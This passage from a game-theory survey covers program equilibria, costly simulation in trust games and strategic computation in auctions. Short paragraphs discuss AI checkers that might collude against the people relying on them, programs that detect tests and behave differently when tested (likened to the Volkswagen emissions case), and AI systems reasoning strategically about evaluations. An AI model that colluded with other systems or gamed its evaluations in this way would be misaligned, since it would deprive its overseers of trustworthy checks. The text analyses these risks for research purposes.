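An if-statement with a false condition is true, so a proof that DIMCID defects can be extended slightly to prove "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects". DIMCID would find this longer proof and defect. A proof that it defects would therefore make it defect, and by the bounded Löb theorem such a proof exists whoever the opponent is. DUPOC then cannot prove that DIMCID cooperates, so it defects too. DIMCID is only a few lines long, but its designers had mispredicted its action against the simplest possible opponent.

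### Proving that a search has failed

The undecided matches arise when one program's action depends on another program's failed search. DBot, for example, runs its opponent against DefectBot and plays the opposite of the opponent's move. DUPOC finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so it defects against DefectBot, and DBot therefore cooperates with DUPOC. To cooperate in return, DUPOC(k) would need a proof of at most k symbols that its own search against DefectBot fails.

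A proof that a search failed would be far longer than the search budget of k symbols if it listed every failed candidate. A shorter proof may exist in some cases, but Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof within the budget cannot exist in every case. Suppose that whenever a search of budget k fails, some proof of at most k symbols shows that the program takes its default action. Consider a program that looks for a proof that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be wrong. So it finds none and defects. By the assumption, a proof of at most k symbols then shows that it defects. The search would have found that proof, so the assumption is false.

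How DUPOC plays against DBot is related to an unsolved problem in logic, which asks how many symbols it takes to prove from the axioms that no proof of up to n symbols leads to a contradiction. The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the number is at least n^ε for some positive ε. If DUPOC can prove that DBot cooperates, then about n symbols are enough, but nobody knows whether so few suffice. In their main results, Duclaux and colleagues assume that no proof of DBot's cooperation fits the budget, so DUPOC defects against DBot and earns 4.

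PrudentBot's success depends on similar proofs. Its second check is to prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The original PrudentBot used stronger axioms for this check, but here all programs share the same ones. Under the main assumption, PrudentBot and DUPOC defect against each other, and so do two PrudentBots. If the proofs they need fit the budget, both pairs cooperate. A bounded PrudentBot therefore exists, but nobody knows whether it works as intended.

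When CUPOD plays CIMCIC, it is uncertain whether either program's proof search succeeds. If CIMCIC finds its proof, both programs cooperate. If it doesn't, CIMCIC defects, and CUPOD defects too if it can prove CIMCIC's defection but cooperates if it can't.

### A library of eight programs

To study equilibria, Duclaux and colleagues restrict players to a library of eight programs, some of them taken from the 2013 LessWrong tournament. Besides CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and DBot, it contains three programs that run their opponents:

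- TitForTatBot runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies its action.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with MirrorBot, a program that simulates its opponent.

Their payoffs are one point lower than those used so far, which does not change the equilibria. On the earlier scale, the player who submits the program on the left earns the following amounts when k is large:

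| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TitForTatBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| DBot | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0* | 3 |
| OBot | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| EBot | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0* | 3 |
| DUPOC | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4* | 1 | 4* | 3 | 4 |
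| CUPOD | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Lean verifies 34 of the 36 pairings outright. The other two, marked with asterisks, depend on the assumption about failed searches, and both become mutual cooperation if the necessary proofs fit the budget. The researchers wrote some of the proofs by hand, and a language-model agent found others.

The equilibria fall into three groups:

- Both players always cooperate and earn 3. Each submits DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9, and CooperateBot or TitForTatBot the rest of the time. CooperateBot's share cannot exceed two thirds, because DefectBot would then earn more than 3.
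- Each player submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both cooperate in 61 per cent of matches, and each earns 2.5 on average.
- Both players always defect and earn 1, by submitting DefectBot alone or mixed with some OBot.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs meet at random and programs that score above average become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every one, usually alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. CUPOD always died out. With the opposite assumption about failed searches, 959 populations reached full cooperation and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended.

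Searching does not reduce a player's payoff in this game. Any penalty for it would break the fully cooperative equilibria, because players could again raise their payoffs by switching to CooperateBot.

Cooperation also requires a large enough search budget. When no proof fits within the budget, DUPOC acts like DefectBot and CUPOD acts like CooperateBot. There is then no fully cooperative equilibrium in the table, because a player can always gain by switching programs. DefectBot earns 4 against CooperateBot alone, OBot earns more than 3 against any mixture that includes TitForTatBot, and TitForTatBot earns 4 against EBot.

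### How much depends on the choice of programs

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with seven, ten and twelve programs, and the same three probabilities of mutual cooperation appeared each time. Every population reached full cooperation with seven programs, but 97.5 per cent did with ten. The ten-program library includes DupocTrollBot, which defects only against DUPOC. DefectBot earns 4 against DupocTrollBot and DUPOC earns 1, which helps defectors when DUPOC is rare. Every population reached full cooperation again when CIMCIC and a related program were added to make twelve.

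These are small variations on one hand-picked list. The equilibrium between two DUPOCs does not depend on the list, because no program can earn more than 3 against DUPOC once k is large enough for the two copies to cooperate. The mixtures of DUPOC and CooperateBot are less secure, because the program described earlier, which recognises CooperateBot by its text, would earn more than 3 against them.

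### When programs see only part of the code

Duclaux and colleagues then weaken transparency. Instead of the opponent's code, each program receives a belief, which lists the programs the opponent might be and the probability of each. The program adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the sum is at least α, its level of caution. Suppose the belief gives DUPOC a probability of 0.5, TitForTatBot 0.3 and DefectBot 0.2. The adapted DUPOC would cooperate with the first two, so it cooperates if α is at most 0.8. It is no longer safe from exploitation, because the actual opponent may be DefectBot.

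Each candidate's probability in the beliefs is proportional to exp(−d/T), where d is the candidate's distance from the actual opponent. A small T puts nearly all the probability on the actual opponent, and a very large T spreads it evenly. Duclaux and colleagues measure distance in two ways, by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently, and by counting the edits that turn one program's code into the other's, relative to its size.

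They define transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes on average. Eight equally likely programs represent three bits of uncertainty, so

t = 1 − H/3,

where H is the average number of bits that remain. At t = 0 the belief reveals nothing, and at t = 1 it identifies the opponent. Full cooperation first becomes an equilibrium at these levels:

| Caution α | Distance by behaviour | Distance by code |
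|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above the threshold, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection remained an equilibrium. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and both players cooperated about 20 per cent of the time. The sharp threshold depends on the assumption about failed searches. With the opposite assumption, fully cooperative equilibria can appear at low transparency, disappear as transparency rises, and return at a higher level.

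Duclaux and colleagues are thinking of AI systems that are supposed to check one another. If such systems cooperate, they could be colluding against the people who rely on the checks, so a designer might want to limit what the systems can learn about each other.

### Assumed uncertainty and limited budgets

In this model, the designer sets the programs' beliefs and the programs use no computation to form them, so the partial transparency does not result from how much computation inspection takes. A program's beliefs may cover several candidate codes, but it analyses each one with its full budget k. In partial inspection, the reverse case, a program has the right code but cannot determine what that code will do. The thresholds therefore do not translate into a number of steps or characters.

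One theorem by Duclaux and colleagues is more useful for thinking about computation budgets. If both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the opponent observes, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. They give black-box testing as an example, because a program can behave well on every test and differently elsewhere.

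A limited budget hides only some changes of this kind. If a program's code is too complex for DUPOC to analyse within k symbols, its author can replace cooperation with defection and DUPOC's search will fail as before. But if DUPOC can prove within its budget that a program cooperates, no defecting program can make the search succeed in the same way. Players can therefore sustain cooperation with a limited budget if they submit programs whose cooperation has a short enough proof.

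## Paying a price to simulate the other player

A program that searches for proofs inspects every opponent, even when the search isn't worth its cost. A player who must pay for each inspection may prefer to inspect only some of the time. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study that choice in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*.

The model adds one action for player 1, "simulate", to an ordinary two-player game. A player who simulates pays a price c, learns which action player 2 has chosen, and plays the best reply to it. Player 2 cannot tell whether this has happened, or cannot react to it. Unlike Fortnow's charge for each step, the price does not depend on how long player 2's program runs. Only player 1 can simulate, so the two programs never run each other.

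### An investor and a program she can test

Alice has $100,000 in savings that earn no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI program to manage the money. If the program cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game is:

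| | Program cooperates | Program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates it | 25 − c, 25 | −c, 0 |

In the game without the last row, trusting a program that defects with probability d earns Alice 25(1 − d) − 100d, or 25 − 125d, on average. This is negative when d is above 20 per cent. If there is any chance that Alice will trust the program, Bobble earns more by having it defect. In every equilibrium, therefore, Alice walks out, both players earn nothing, and the program would defect at least 20 per cent of the time if she trusted it.

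Now suppose that Bobble shows Alice part of the source code, and that she can pay a programmer 7 (that is, $7,000) to run the program in a sandbox and find out what it will do. If she always paid, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save the 7 by trusting the program blindly. If she always trusted it blindly, Bobble would defect. In the equilibrium that makes cooperation possible, both players randomise:

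- Bobble's program defects with probability 7/100.
- Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6.

Cooperating earns Bobble 25 whether Alice trusts blindly or simulates. Defecting earns 150 if she trusts blindly and 0 if she simulates. Since she trusts blindly with probability 1/6, defecting earns 150 × 1/6 = 25 on average, so Bobble has no reason to prefer one to the other.

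Alice earns 16.25 whether she trusts blindly (25 × 0.93 − 100 × 0.07) or simulates (25 × 0.93 − 7), so she too is indifferent. Both choices are better for her than walking out. Compared with the game in which Alice cannot simulate, she therefore gains 16.25 and the other player gains 25.

Alice still earns 8.75 less than she would with a program she could trust without testing. On average, she pays 5.83 for simulations, misses 1.75 in profits when the program defects, and loses 1.17 to theft. Theft happens in about one game in 86, when the program defects and she has not tested it.

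### Where the cooperative equilibrium ends

For a general price c, Alice is indifferent between trusting and simulating if

25 − 125d = 25(1 − d) − c, which gives d = c/100.

Her average payoff is then 25 − 1.25c. It reaches zero at c = 20, and above that price she does better by walking out, so the equilibrium disappears:

| Price of simulation | Program defects | Alice simulates | Alice earns | Bobble earns |
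|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 83.3% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 83.3% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 83.3% | 6.25 | 25 |
| 20 | 20% | 83.3% | 0 | 25 |
| Above 20 | at least 20% | never | 0 | 0 |

Bobble earns the same amount at any simulation price up to 20 and nothing at higher prices, so it may be willing to pay part of a high price. Suppose a simulation costs 30 and Bobble pays 11 of that whenever Alice orders one. Alice then pays only 19, which restores the cooperative equilibrium. She earns 1.25 and Bobble earns 15.83, whereas both would earn nothing without Bobble's contribution.

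The original equilibrium, in which Alice walks out, still exists at any price of zero or more, so making simulation available allows the players to cooperate but does not ensure it. At a price of 7, this equilibrium requires the program to defect at least 72 per cent of the time, since otherwise Alice would gain by simulating.

### Why the program has to stay unpredictable

The limit of 20 comes from the value of information. This is the difference between what player 1 would earn on average by always knowing player 2's action and what she earns from the best reply she can choose without knowing it:

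V = Σ π₂(b) × max over a of u₁(a, b) − max over a of Σ π₂(b) × u₁(a, b),

where a and b are the two players' actions, π₂(b) is the probability that player 2 chooses b, and each sum runs over all of player 2's actions.

Simulating earns player 1 V − c more than her best choice without simulation, where V is the value of information and c is the price of simulating. She never simulates if V is below c and always does if V is above c, so if she simulates only some of the time, V must equal c.

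In the trust game, V is 100d when d is at most 20 per cent, because Alice would trust Bobble without a simulation, and simulating saves her from the occasional theft. When d is higher, she would walk out without a simulation, so simulating helps only when it finds a program that cooperates, and V is 25(1 − d). V reaches its maximum of 20 when d is 20 per cent, where Alice is indifferent between trusting and walking out. She would therefore never pay more than 20 to simulate Bobble, however he behaves.

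If the program were certain to cooperate, V would be zero and Alice would not pay even a small price to simulate it. She pays only because the program sometimes defects, so whenever the price is above zero, the program defects with some probability in equilibrium. That probability approaches zero as the price does.

### What a lower price changes

In the table above, Alice simulates five times out of six at every price up to 20, so making simulation cheaper within that range doesn't make her simulate more often. Only the program's behaviour changes with the price.

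Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that every game has a finite number of prices, called breakpoints, at which the equilibria can change abruptly. In the trust game, these are 0 and 20. They also prove that between two breakpoints, each equilibrium can continue as the price changes, with the simulator's probabilities staying fixed and the simulated player's changing linearly.

This is because each player's probabilities have to keep the other player indifferent. Bobble does not pay for simulation, so the price does not affect how often Alice has to simulate to keep Bobble indifferent. Alice does pay, so Bobble's probabilities have to change with the price. Alice would simulate more often if stealing were more tempting. For example, if Bobble could take 300 instead of 150, she would simulate 11 times out of 12.

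A game can have many breakpoints. Suppose Alice and Bob want to meet at one of several cafés but cannot agree on one beforehand. Every group of cafés has an equilibrium in which both choose at random within that group. This equilibrium exists only if simulating Bob costs Alice at least as much as knowing his choice is worth to her. With two cafés, each worth 1 if they meet there, they meet half the time. Knowing Bob's choice is therefore worth 0.5 to Alice, and the equilibrium disappears if simulation costs less than that. This value usually differs between groups, so ten cafés can produce about a thousand breakpoints.

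If the price is negative, so that somebody pays player 1 to simulate, she always does. Player 2 then in effect moves first and player 1 sees the move, as in a game of public commitment. In the trust game, this removes the equilibrium in which Alice walks out.

### When cheap simulation helps both players

Simulation helps when the only obstacle to cooperation is that player 1 cannot trust player 2. Kovařík and colleagues call a game a generalised trust game if having player 2 publicly commit to an action first would always leave both players better off than any equilibrium of the original game. They prove that if the price of simulation is low enough, such a game has an equilibrium with simulation that is better for both players than any equilibrium without it. The theorem excludes games in which player 1 has several equally good replies and the choice among them affects player 2's payoff.

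The Prisoner's Dilemma is not a generalised trust game. Defecting is player 1's best reply to either action, so she gains nothing from knowing player 2's action and never pays to simulate. FairBot could use simulation in the Prisoner's Dilemma because its code commits it to copying the opponent's action. In this model, a player who has simulated the other always chooses the reply with the highest payoff for her and cannot commit to rewarding cooperation. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits where their results apply.

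Simulation can also make a game easier to analyse when its price is low. Suppose the payoffs are random numbers, so there are no ties, and the price is below the first breakpoint above zero. In any equilibrium, either both players take fixed actions or each randomises between exactly two. In the second case, player 1 either simulates or takes one particular action, while player 2 usually takes a baseline action but sometimes deviates.

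The deviation most likely to tempt player 2 is the one with the highest ratio of the gain if player 1 does not simulate to the loss if she does. In the trust game, Bobble gains 125 by stealing if Alice trusts blindly and loses 25 if she simulates. The ratio is 5 to 1, so Bobble is indifferent between stealing and not stealing when Alice simulates five times as often as she trusts blindly. Because the equilibria have this simple form, a computer can find all of them in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

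This shortcut does not work for games in general. Any game whose equilibria are hard to find can be added to a trust game, so that the players go on to play it if Alice trusts a program that defects. Finding the equilibria of the combined game with simulation then requires finding those of the hard game. It is also co-NP-hard to determine whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as all the original ones, so no known method is fast in every case.

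### Games in which simulation does harm

Outside trust games, the ability to simulate can hurt the player who is simulated, the player who simulates, or both. In the following examples from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice can simulate Bob. The last column gives the payoffs in the equilibrium that simulation adds when its price is close to zero, with Alice's payoff first:

| Game | Without simulation | With cheap simulation |
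|---|---|---|
| Guessing a number from 1 to 10 | −0.8, 0.8 | 1, −1 |
| Commitment game | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Password game | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |

In the guessing game, Bob picks a number and pays Alice 1 if she guesses it, and she pays him 1 if she doesn't. Simulating Bob lets her guess correctly every time instead of one time in ten. More generally, the ability to simulate never lowers the simulator's equilibrium payoff in any zero-sum game.

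The commitment game has these payoffs:

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob plays left because it earns him one point more than right whatever Alice does. Alice therefore plays down and earns 2. But if Bob expects her to simulate him, he prefers to play right, because she will reply with up and he will earn 2 instead of 1. At a price of 0.1, for example, in one equilibrium Alice simulates half the time and otherwise plays up, while Bob plays right 95 per cent of the time. Alice earns 0.95 and Bob earns 2.

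Alice doesn't have to simulate, but having the option still hurts her if Bob expects her to use it. This resembles the earlier game of Chicken, in which the program with ten times the budget found out only that it should swerve. The equilibrium that gives Alice 2 also remains, as long as simulation has a positive price. At a price of zero, this equilibrium becomes fragile, because simulating costs Alice nothing and protects her if Bob plays right by mistake. If somebody pays her to simulate, the equilibrium disappears.

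In Chicken, the effect of paying Alice to simulate Bob depends on which equilibrium the players would have reached otherwise. With the earlier payoffs, the subsidy leaves only the equilibrium in which Bob goes straight and Alice swerves. She then earns 1 plus the subsidy, compared with 4, 2 or 1 in the equilibria without simulation. But if Alice and Bob just want to meet in the same place, a subsidy helps both, because Bob can go to the place they both prefer and rely on Alice to follow.

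Simulation hurts both players in the password game because cooperation depends on a secret. Alice proposes a joint business to Bob, and if he accepts, each earns 100. Bob keeps his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. Alice can leave the account alone or guess the password once. A correct guess raises her payoff to 200 and leaves Bob with −10, while a wrong guess sends her to prison, for a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation she doesn't guess. If she can learn the password by simulating Bob for less than 100, she gains by stealing. Bob expects this and refuses the joint business.

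These dangers can also combine so that the best price for simulation is above zero but low enough that simulating is still worthwhile. Suppose Alice first decides whether to deal with Bob. If she does, Bob can choose the joint business with its password, choose a guessing game with stakes of 150 that Alice almost always loses unless she simulates him, or decline to play.

| Price of simulation | What happens | Payoffs |
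|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alice would win the guessing game or steal the password, so Bob declines | 0, 0 |
| 101 | Bob nearly always chooses the joint business, and Alice simulates a quarter of the time | about 99, 75 |
| Prohibitive | Bob would choose the guessing game, so Alice walks out | 0, 0 |

Stealing the password gains Alice 100, so she would not pay 101 to simulate Bob for that alone. Winning the guessing game instead of losing it gains her 300, which justifies the price if Bob is likely enough to choose that game. He chooses it with probability 1/200. (The paper prints 1/400, but its payoffs give 1/200.) Once Alice has paid to simulate Bob, she also steals the password if she finds one, so Bob earns about 75 instead of 100. The same equilibrium exists at prices up to 180, but Alice's payoff falls as the price rises.

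### A simulator that cannot predict coin flips

Alice can learn a randomly chosen password only because the original model makes the strong assumption that simulation reveals the action player 2 will take, including the result of any random choice. But as the 2013 tournament showed, simulating a program that flips a coin reveals little about the next flip.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets Alice learn only the probabilities with which Bob's program acts. If the program plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, simulating it doesn't help her. But if Bob chooses with equal probability among three programs that each always play a different one of these actions, simulating the chosen program tells her which action is coming. So in this model it matters whether the randomness is inside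 the program or in Bob's choice of program, although the two look identical to an opponent who doesn't simulate.

This change alone destroys cooperation in the basic trust game. The sequel uses somewhat different payoffs and adds a version in which Alice can trust the program partially, for example by keeping her money in a safer but less profitable place. The program cannot detect how much she trusts it.

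| | Program cooperates | Program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice trusts it partially | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out instead | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without the middle row, the argument against cooperation runs as follows:

1. Suppose Bob submits a program that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time. Alice would still trust it after a simulation, because trusting earns her 18.8 on average, and Bob would gain from the occasional theft.
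2. He can keep lowering the rate to 100/120, or 83.3 per cent, where trusting earns Alice exactly zero. The price of the simulation doesn't stop him sooner, because Alice has already paid it when she decides whether to trust the program.
3. Alice foresees that she will earn nothing after a simulation, so she does not pay for one. Without simulations, Bob defects and Alice walks out.

Kovařík and colleagues extend this result to every game in which player 2 observes player 1's action before replying, provided that player 2 never chooses a reply when another would benefit one player without hurting the other. The trust game fits this description, because the program can steal only after Alice has handed over the money. In such games, player 2 can offer terms so poor that player 1 gains less from simulating player 2 than the price of doing so.

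Partial trust gives Alice a better alternative, which limits how far Bob can lower the program's probability of cooperating. She prefers full trust only if that probability is at least 75/85, or 88.2 per cent. If Bob goes lower, she switches to partial trust, which reduces his payoff. At 88.2 per cent, she earns 5.88, which she can put towards the cost of the simulation.

At a price of 2, the resulting equilibrium works like this:

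- Bob submits the program that cooperates 88.2 per cent of the time with probability 92 per cent, and otherwise one that always defects.
- Alice simulates with probability 31 per cent. She fully trusts the first program and walks out on the second. The rest of the time she trusts partially without looking.

Alice earns 3.41 on average and Bob 17.24, while both would earn nothing without simulation. As in the original model, the share of programs that always defect is proportional to the price. This equilibrium exists at prices up to about 4.76.

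Simulation can also help when players must both coordinate and trust each other. In another example, each player chooses one of two projects or opts out, and they enter a trust game only if they choose the same project. Without simulation, both opt out and earn 1. Within either project, Alice can secure 9 or 10 by walking out at the second stage, so Bob's program must offer her at least that much to keep her trust. This leaves her enough to pay to find out which project Bob has chosen. The two prefer different projects, and in equilibrium Bob usually chooses Alice's favourite and sometimes his own.

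In the password game, the weaker form of simulation is an advantage because Alice can learn that the program picks its password at random, but not which password it will pick, so Bob can safely accept the joint business. Kovařík and colleagues combine this game with partial trust to build a case where learning the probabilities helps both players but learning the exact action does not.

Every equilibrium of the original game is also an equilibrium of the new model, whatever the price. If Bob always submits the same program, Alice already knows its probabilities in equilibrium, so she would learn nothing new by simulating it. In the original model, an equilibrium in which Bob randomised could disappear if the price was low enough. Deciding whether the new kind of simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players is again computationally hard (in this case, NP-hard).

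### Observation that is free but unreliable

Economists have also studied paying to observe an opponent. Felix Várdy analysed essentially the original model in 2004, though he focused mainly on how much player 2 gains from moving first. In the same year, Eilon Solan and Leeat Yariv let a player buy a possibly incorrect signal about the opponent's action.

In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) remove the price but keep the unreliability. They call players translucent if a change of plan may become visible to others before they act. In their example, two large firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing earns a small reward r, and being sued costs a large amount p, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and believes that a decision to sue would leak with probability ε and that the other firm would respond by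 suing.

A firm that switches from cooperating to suing gains the reward r, but expects to lose εp because of the leak, where p is the penalty. If εp is greater than r, neither firm sues. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 20, for example, a chance ε of more than 5 per cent is enough.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, a player who plans to defect expects 4 if the plan stays secret and 1 if it leaks. If the probability of a leak is ε, the average is 4 − 3ε, so cooperating is at least as good when ε is one third or more. The ε-grounded FairBot, which uses ε in its other meaning, likewise makes defection unprofitable if it looks at its opponent at least one third of the time.

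Translucent players can cooperate all the time, whereas Bobble's program has to defect occasionally. Among translucent players, a leak happens with a fixed probability that nobody chooses or pays for, so the chance of being observed deters defection even if nobody ever defects. Bobble's program has to defect occasionally because Alice will pay for a simulation only if there is a real chance that it will change what she does.

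The result depends on what players believe would happen if they changed their plans. In Halpern and Pass's main theorem, players may believe that any change of plan could affect what the others do, as long as they believe that the others would still act rationally. The theorem then rules out a strategy only if its best payoff is lower than some alternative's worst payoff, and repeats this test on the strategies that remain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting can earn as little as 1 and cooperating as much as 3, so both strategies survive, which means that translucency allows players to cooperate but does not imply that they will.

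Halpern and Pass considered modelling the leaks as explicit moves in a longer game. But a player who learns of a leaked plan may change plans too, and that change may leak in turn, so the chain of responses has no natural end. It also becomes unclear what it means to intend an action. Halpern and Pass avoid these problems by modelling only what each player believes the final outcome of a change would be. Unlike in a program game, the players do not need to know each other's actual plans.

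The idea may also apply to people, whose faces and bodies can show guilt. Capraro and Halpern (2014) report in *Translucent Players* that the idea accounts for many of the regularities in how people behave in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in games about pricing and contributions to a public good.

### Faulty tests and programs that recognise them

Leaks can fail, but in the simulation games a player who pays to simulate always gets a correct answer. Real tests are less dependable because a simulation may miss part of the program, or a few trial runs may show what the program did in those runs without revealing the probability of each action. Kovařík and colleagues leave that last case to future work. Alice would learn even less from a few samples than she does from the exact probabilities.

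The price can also depend on the players. Bob may write a program that is easy to analyse if he wants Alice's trust, or an obscure one if he expects her to use the results against him. But he probably cannot bring the price down to zero. Kovařík and colleagues point out that even if he paid Alice to run the test, she would be tempted to do it less thoroughly and keep some of the money. Removing the equilibrium in which she walks out is therefore hard, because it requires a negative price.

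The 2023 paper lists further obstacles. Bobble might give Alice fake source code, replace the program after she has tested it, or refuse to share the code because it contains trade secrets. And if the program can distinguish a simulation from the real game, Alice gains nothing from the 7 she spends on simulating it.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, compare this to the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests. They add that a tested program must also forget whether it has already been through a simulation, since it could otherwise work out that the next run is real. They built benchmark problems in which a player forgets such information, including some based on simulation games. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that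 AI testers should allow for the possibility that a system understands its situation and reasons strategically about the test.

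## Spending computation on a rival's problem: bidders and experimental subjects

Alice knows what each outcome is worth to her before she spends computation on simulating Bobble's program, but bidders in an auction often don't know what winning is worth to them. A haulage company bidding for a delivery contract has to plan the routes to find out what the work would cost, and good routes are hard to compute. If the company knows a competitor's trucks and depots, it can also work on the competitor's routes to predict the competing bid, but this uses time or money it could have spent on its own planning.

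Kate Larson and Tuomas Sandholm first studied this choice in bargaining. In *Bargaining with limited computation* (2001), two agents each have a hard problem and might gain by pooling them. As in an earlier version of the model, *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, each agent can compute on its own problem, the other's problem or the joint one. At a deadline they decide whether to carry out the joint solution and how to divide its value.

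Suppose two hauliers would pay 100 and 80 to run their routes separately, but 150 in total under a shared plan. If the first has worked out that the second's route would cost 80, it can ask the second to pay just under 80 and pay little more than 70 itself. Without that number, it may ask for too much and lose the deal, or ask for too little.

### Performance profiles and deliberation equilibrium

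Larson and Sandholm's *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions* (2001) extended the idea to bidders. Their agents use anytime algorithms, which improve a solution step by step and can return the best one so far whenever they stop. A performance profile records how much such an algorithm usually improves its solution with each step. They represent the profile as a tree so that an agent can account for the results it has already seen.

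A later paper, *Experiments on deliberation equilibria in auctions*, includes one profile for scheduling jobs in a factory. The first step of computation produces a schedule with lateness penalties of roughly 0 in 81 per cent of cases, 25,000 in 17 per cent and 50,000 in 2 per cent. If the result is 25,000, a second step has a 3.6 per cent chance of reducing it to 0, which saves 900 on average. A second step never improves the other two results.

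One part of an agent's strategy determines which problem to compute on next, if any, given the results and bids so far, and the other determines what to bid. A deliberation equilibrium is an equilibrium in these combined strategies, so no agent can gain by changing how it computes or bids. Like machine games, this model counts the cost of computation, but it also specifies whose problem each computing step is used on.

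Larson and Sandholm use the term "strong strategic computation" for an agent spending computing steps on another agent's valuation problem, which they later call "strategic deliberation". In weak strategic computation, an agent only consults the rival's performance profile, which takes no steps.

All agents know each other's profiles and have the same algorithms. A bidder can therefore reproduce a rival's result exactly, unless the rival's algorithm uses random numbers. In that case the bidder can try different random numbers to see what the rival might have found, but can't tell which result the rival actually got. Programs that simulate randomized programs have the same problem.

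### Free until a deadline, or charged by the step

Computation can be limited in two ways. It may be free until a deadline, or the agent may have unlimited time but pay for every step. Larson and Sandholm call these limited and costly computation, and compare where strategic computation can occur in equilibrium:

| Auction | Do fully rational bidders speculate about rivals? | Limited computation | Costly computation |
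|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey | No | No | Yes |
| English | No | No | Yes |
| First-price sealed-bid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dutch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalised Vickrey, deterministic profiles | No | Weak only | Weak only |
| Generalised Vickrey, stochastic profiles | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a Dutch auction the price falls until somebody accepts it. In both, a bidder who knows that a rival's value is low can win at a lower price, so bidders have a reason to spend computation on working out their rivals' values.

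In a Vickrey auction the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and in an English auction the price rises until one bidder is left. In both, a bidder that knows its own value does best to bid up to that value, whatever the others do. If computing steps are free until a deadline, a bidder therefore has no reason to spend any of them on a rival's problem. But if every step costs something, a bidder that expects to lose would rather not pay to work out its own value, and working on the rival's problem may show whether it will lose.

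The generalised Vickrey auction sells several items at once, in bundles. Even when computing steps are free, the deadline limits how many a bidder can take, so it has to choose which bundles to evaluate. If it learns that a rival values one bundle highly, it has reason to work on another. But if profiles are deterministic, the profile already shows what the rival's algorithm will find, so the bidder gains nothing by running it.

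"Yes" in the table means that strategic computation occurs in some equilibria, but not all. In an English auction with costly computation, for example, it can occur only if at least two bidders have stochastic profiles.

### When a step on the rival is worth more

Larson and Sandholm prove the result for English auctions with a two-bidder example. In this version, which uses new numbers, Ana and Ben bid for a warehouse that is useless to either of them without a plan for using it.

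- Ana's plan takes one step, which costs her nothing. The warehouse turns out to be worth 100 to her with probability p, and otherwise 30.
- Ben's plan takes two steps, which cost him 1 each. The warehouse is equally likely to be worth 60 or 10 to him.
- Ben can also work out Ana's value in one step, at a cost of 1.

When the price nears 10, Ben has to decide what to do. He can't learn anything from Ana's bids yet, because she will go to 30 in either case. To find out whether she stops there, he has to bid more than 30, and if she does stop, he has bought the warehouse.

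Ben can profit only if Ana's value is 30 and his own is 60, in which case he gains 30 before costs. This has a probability of (1 − p)/2, so it is worth 15(1 − p) on average. If he works out his own value first, he always pays 2, and earns

15(1 − p) − 2.

If he starts with Ana's value, he pays 1 and withdraws if it is 100. Only if it is 30 does he pay 2 more for his own plan, so he earns

15(1 − p) − 1 − 2(1 − p).

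He could also bid without computing and plan only if he wins. He wins with probability 1 − p, and then gets something worth 35 on average, less 2 for planning, and pays 30 for it, so his expected profit is 3(1 − p).

| Ben's choice | p = 0.3 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
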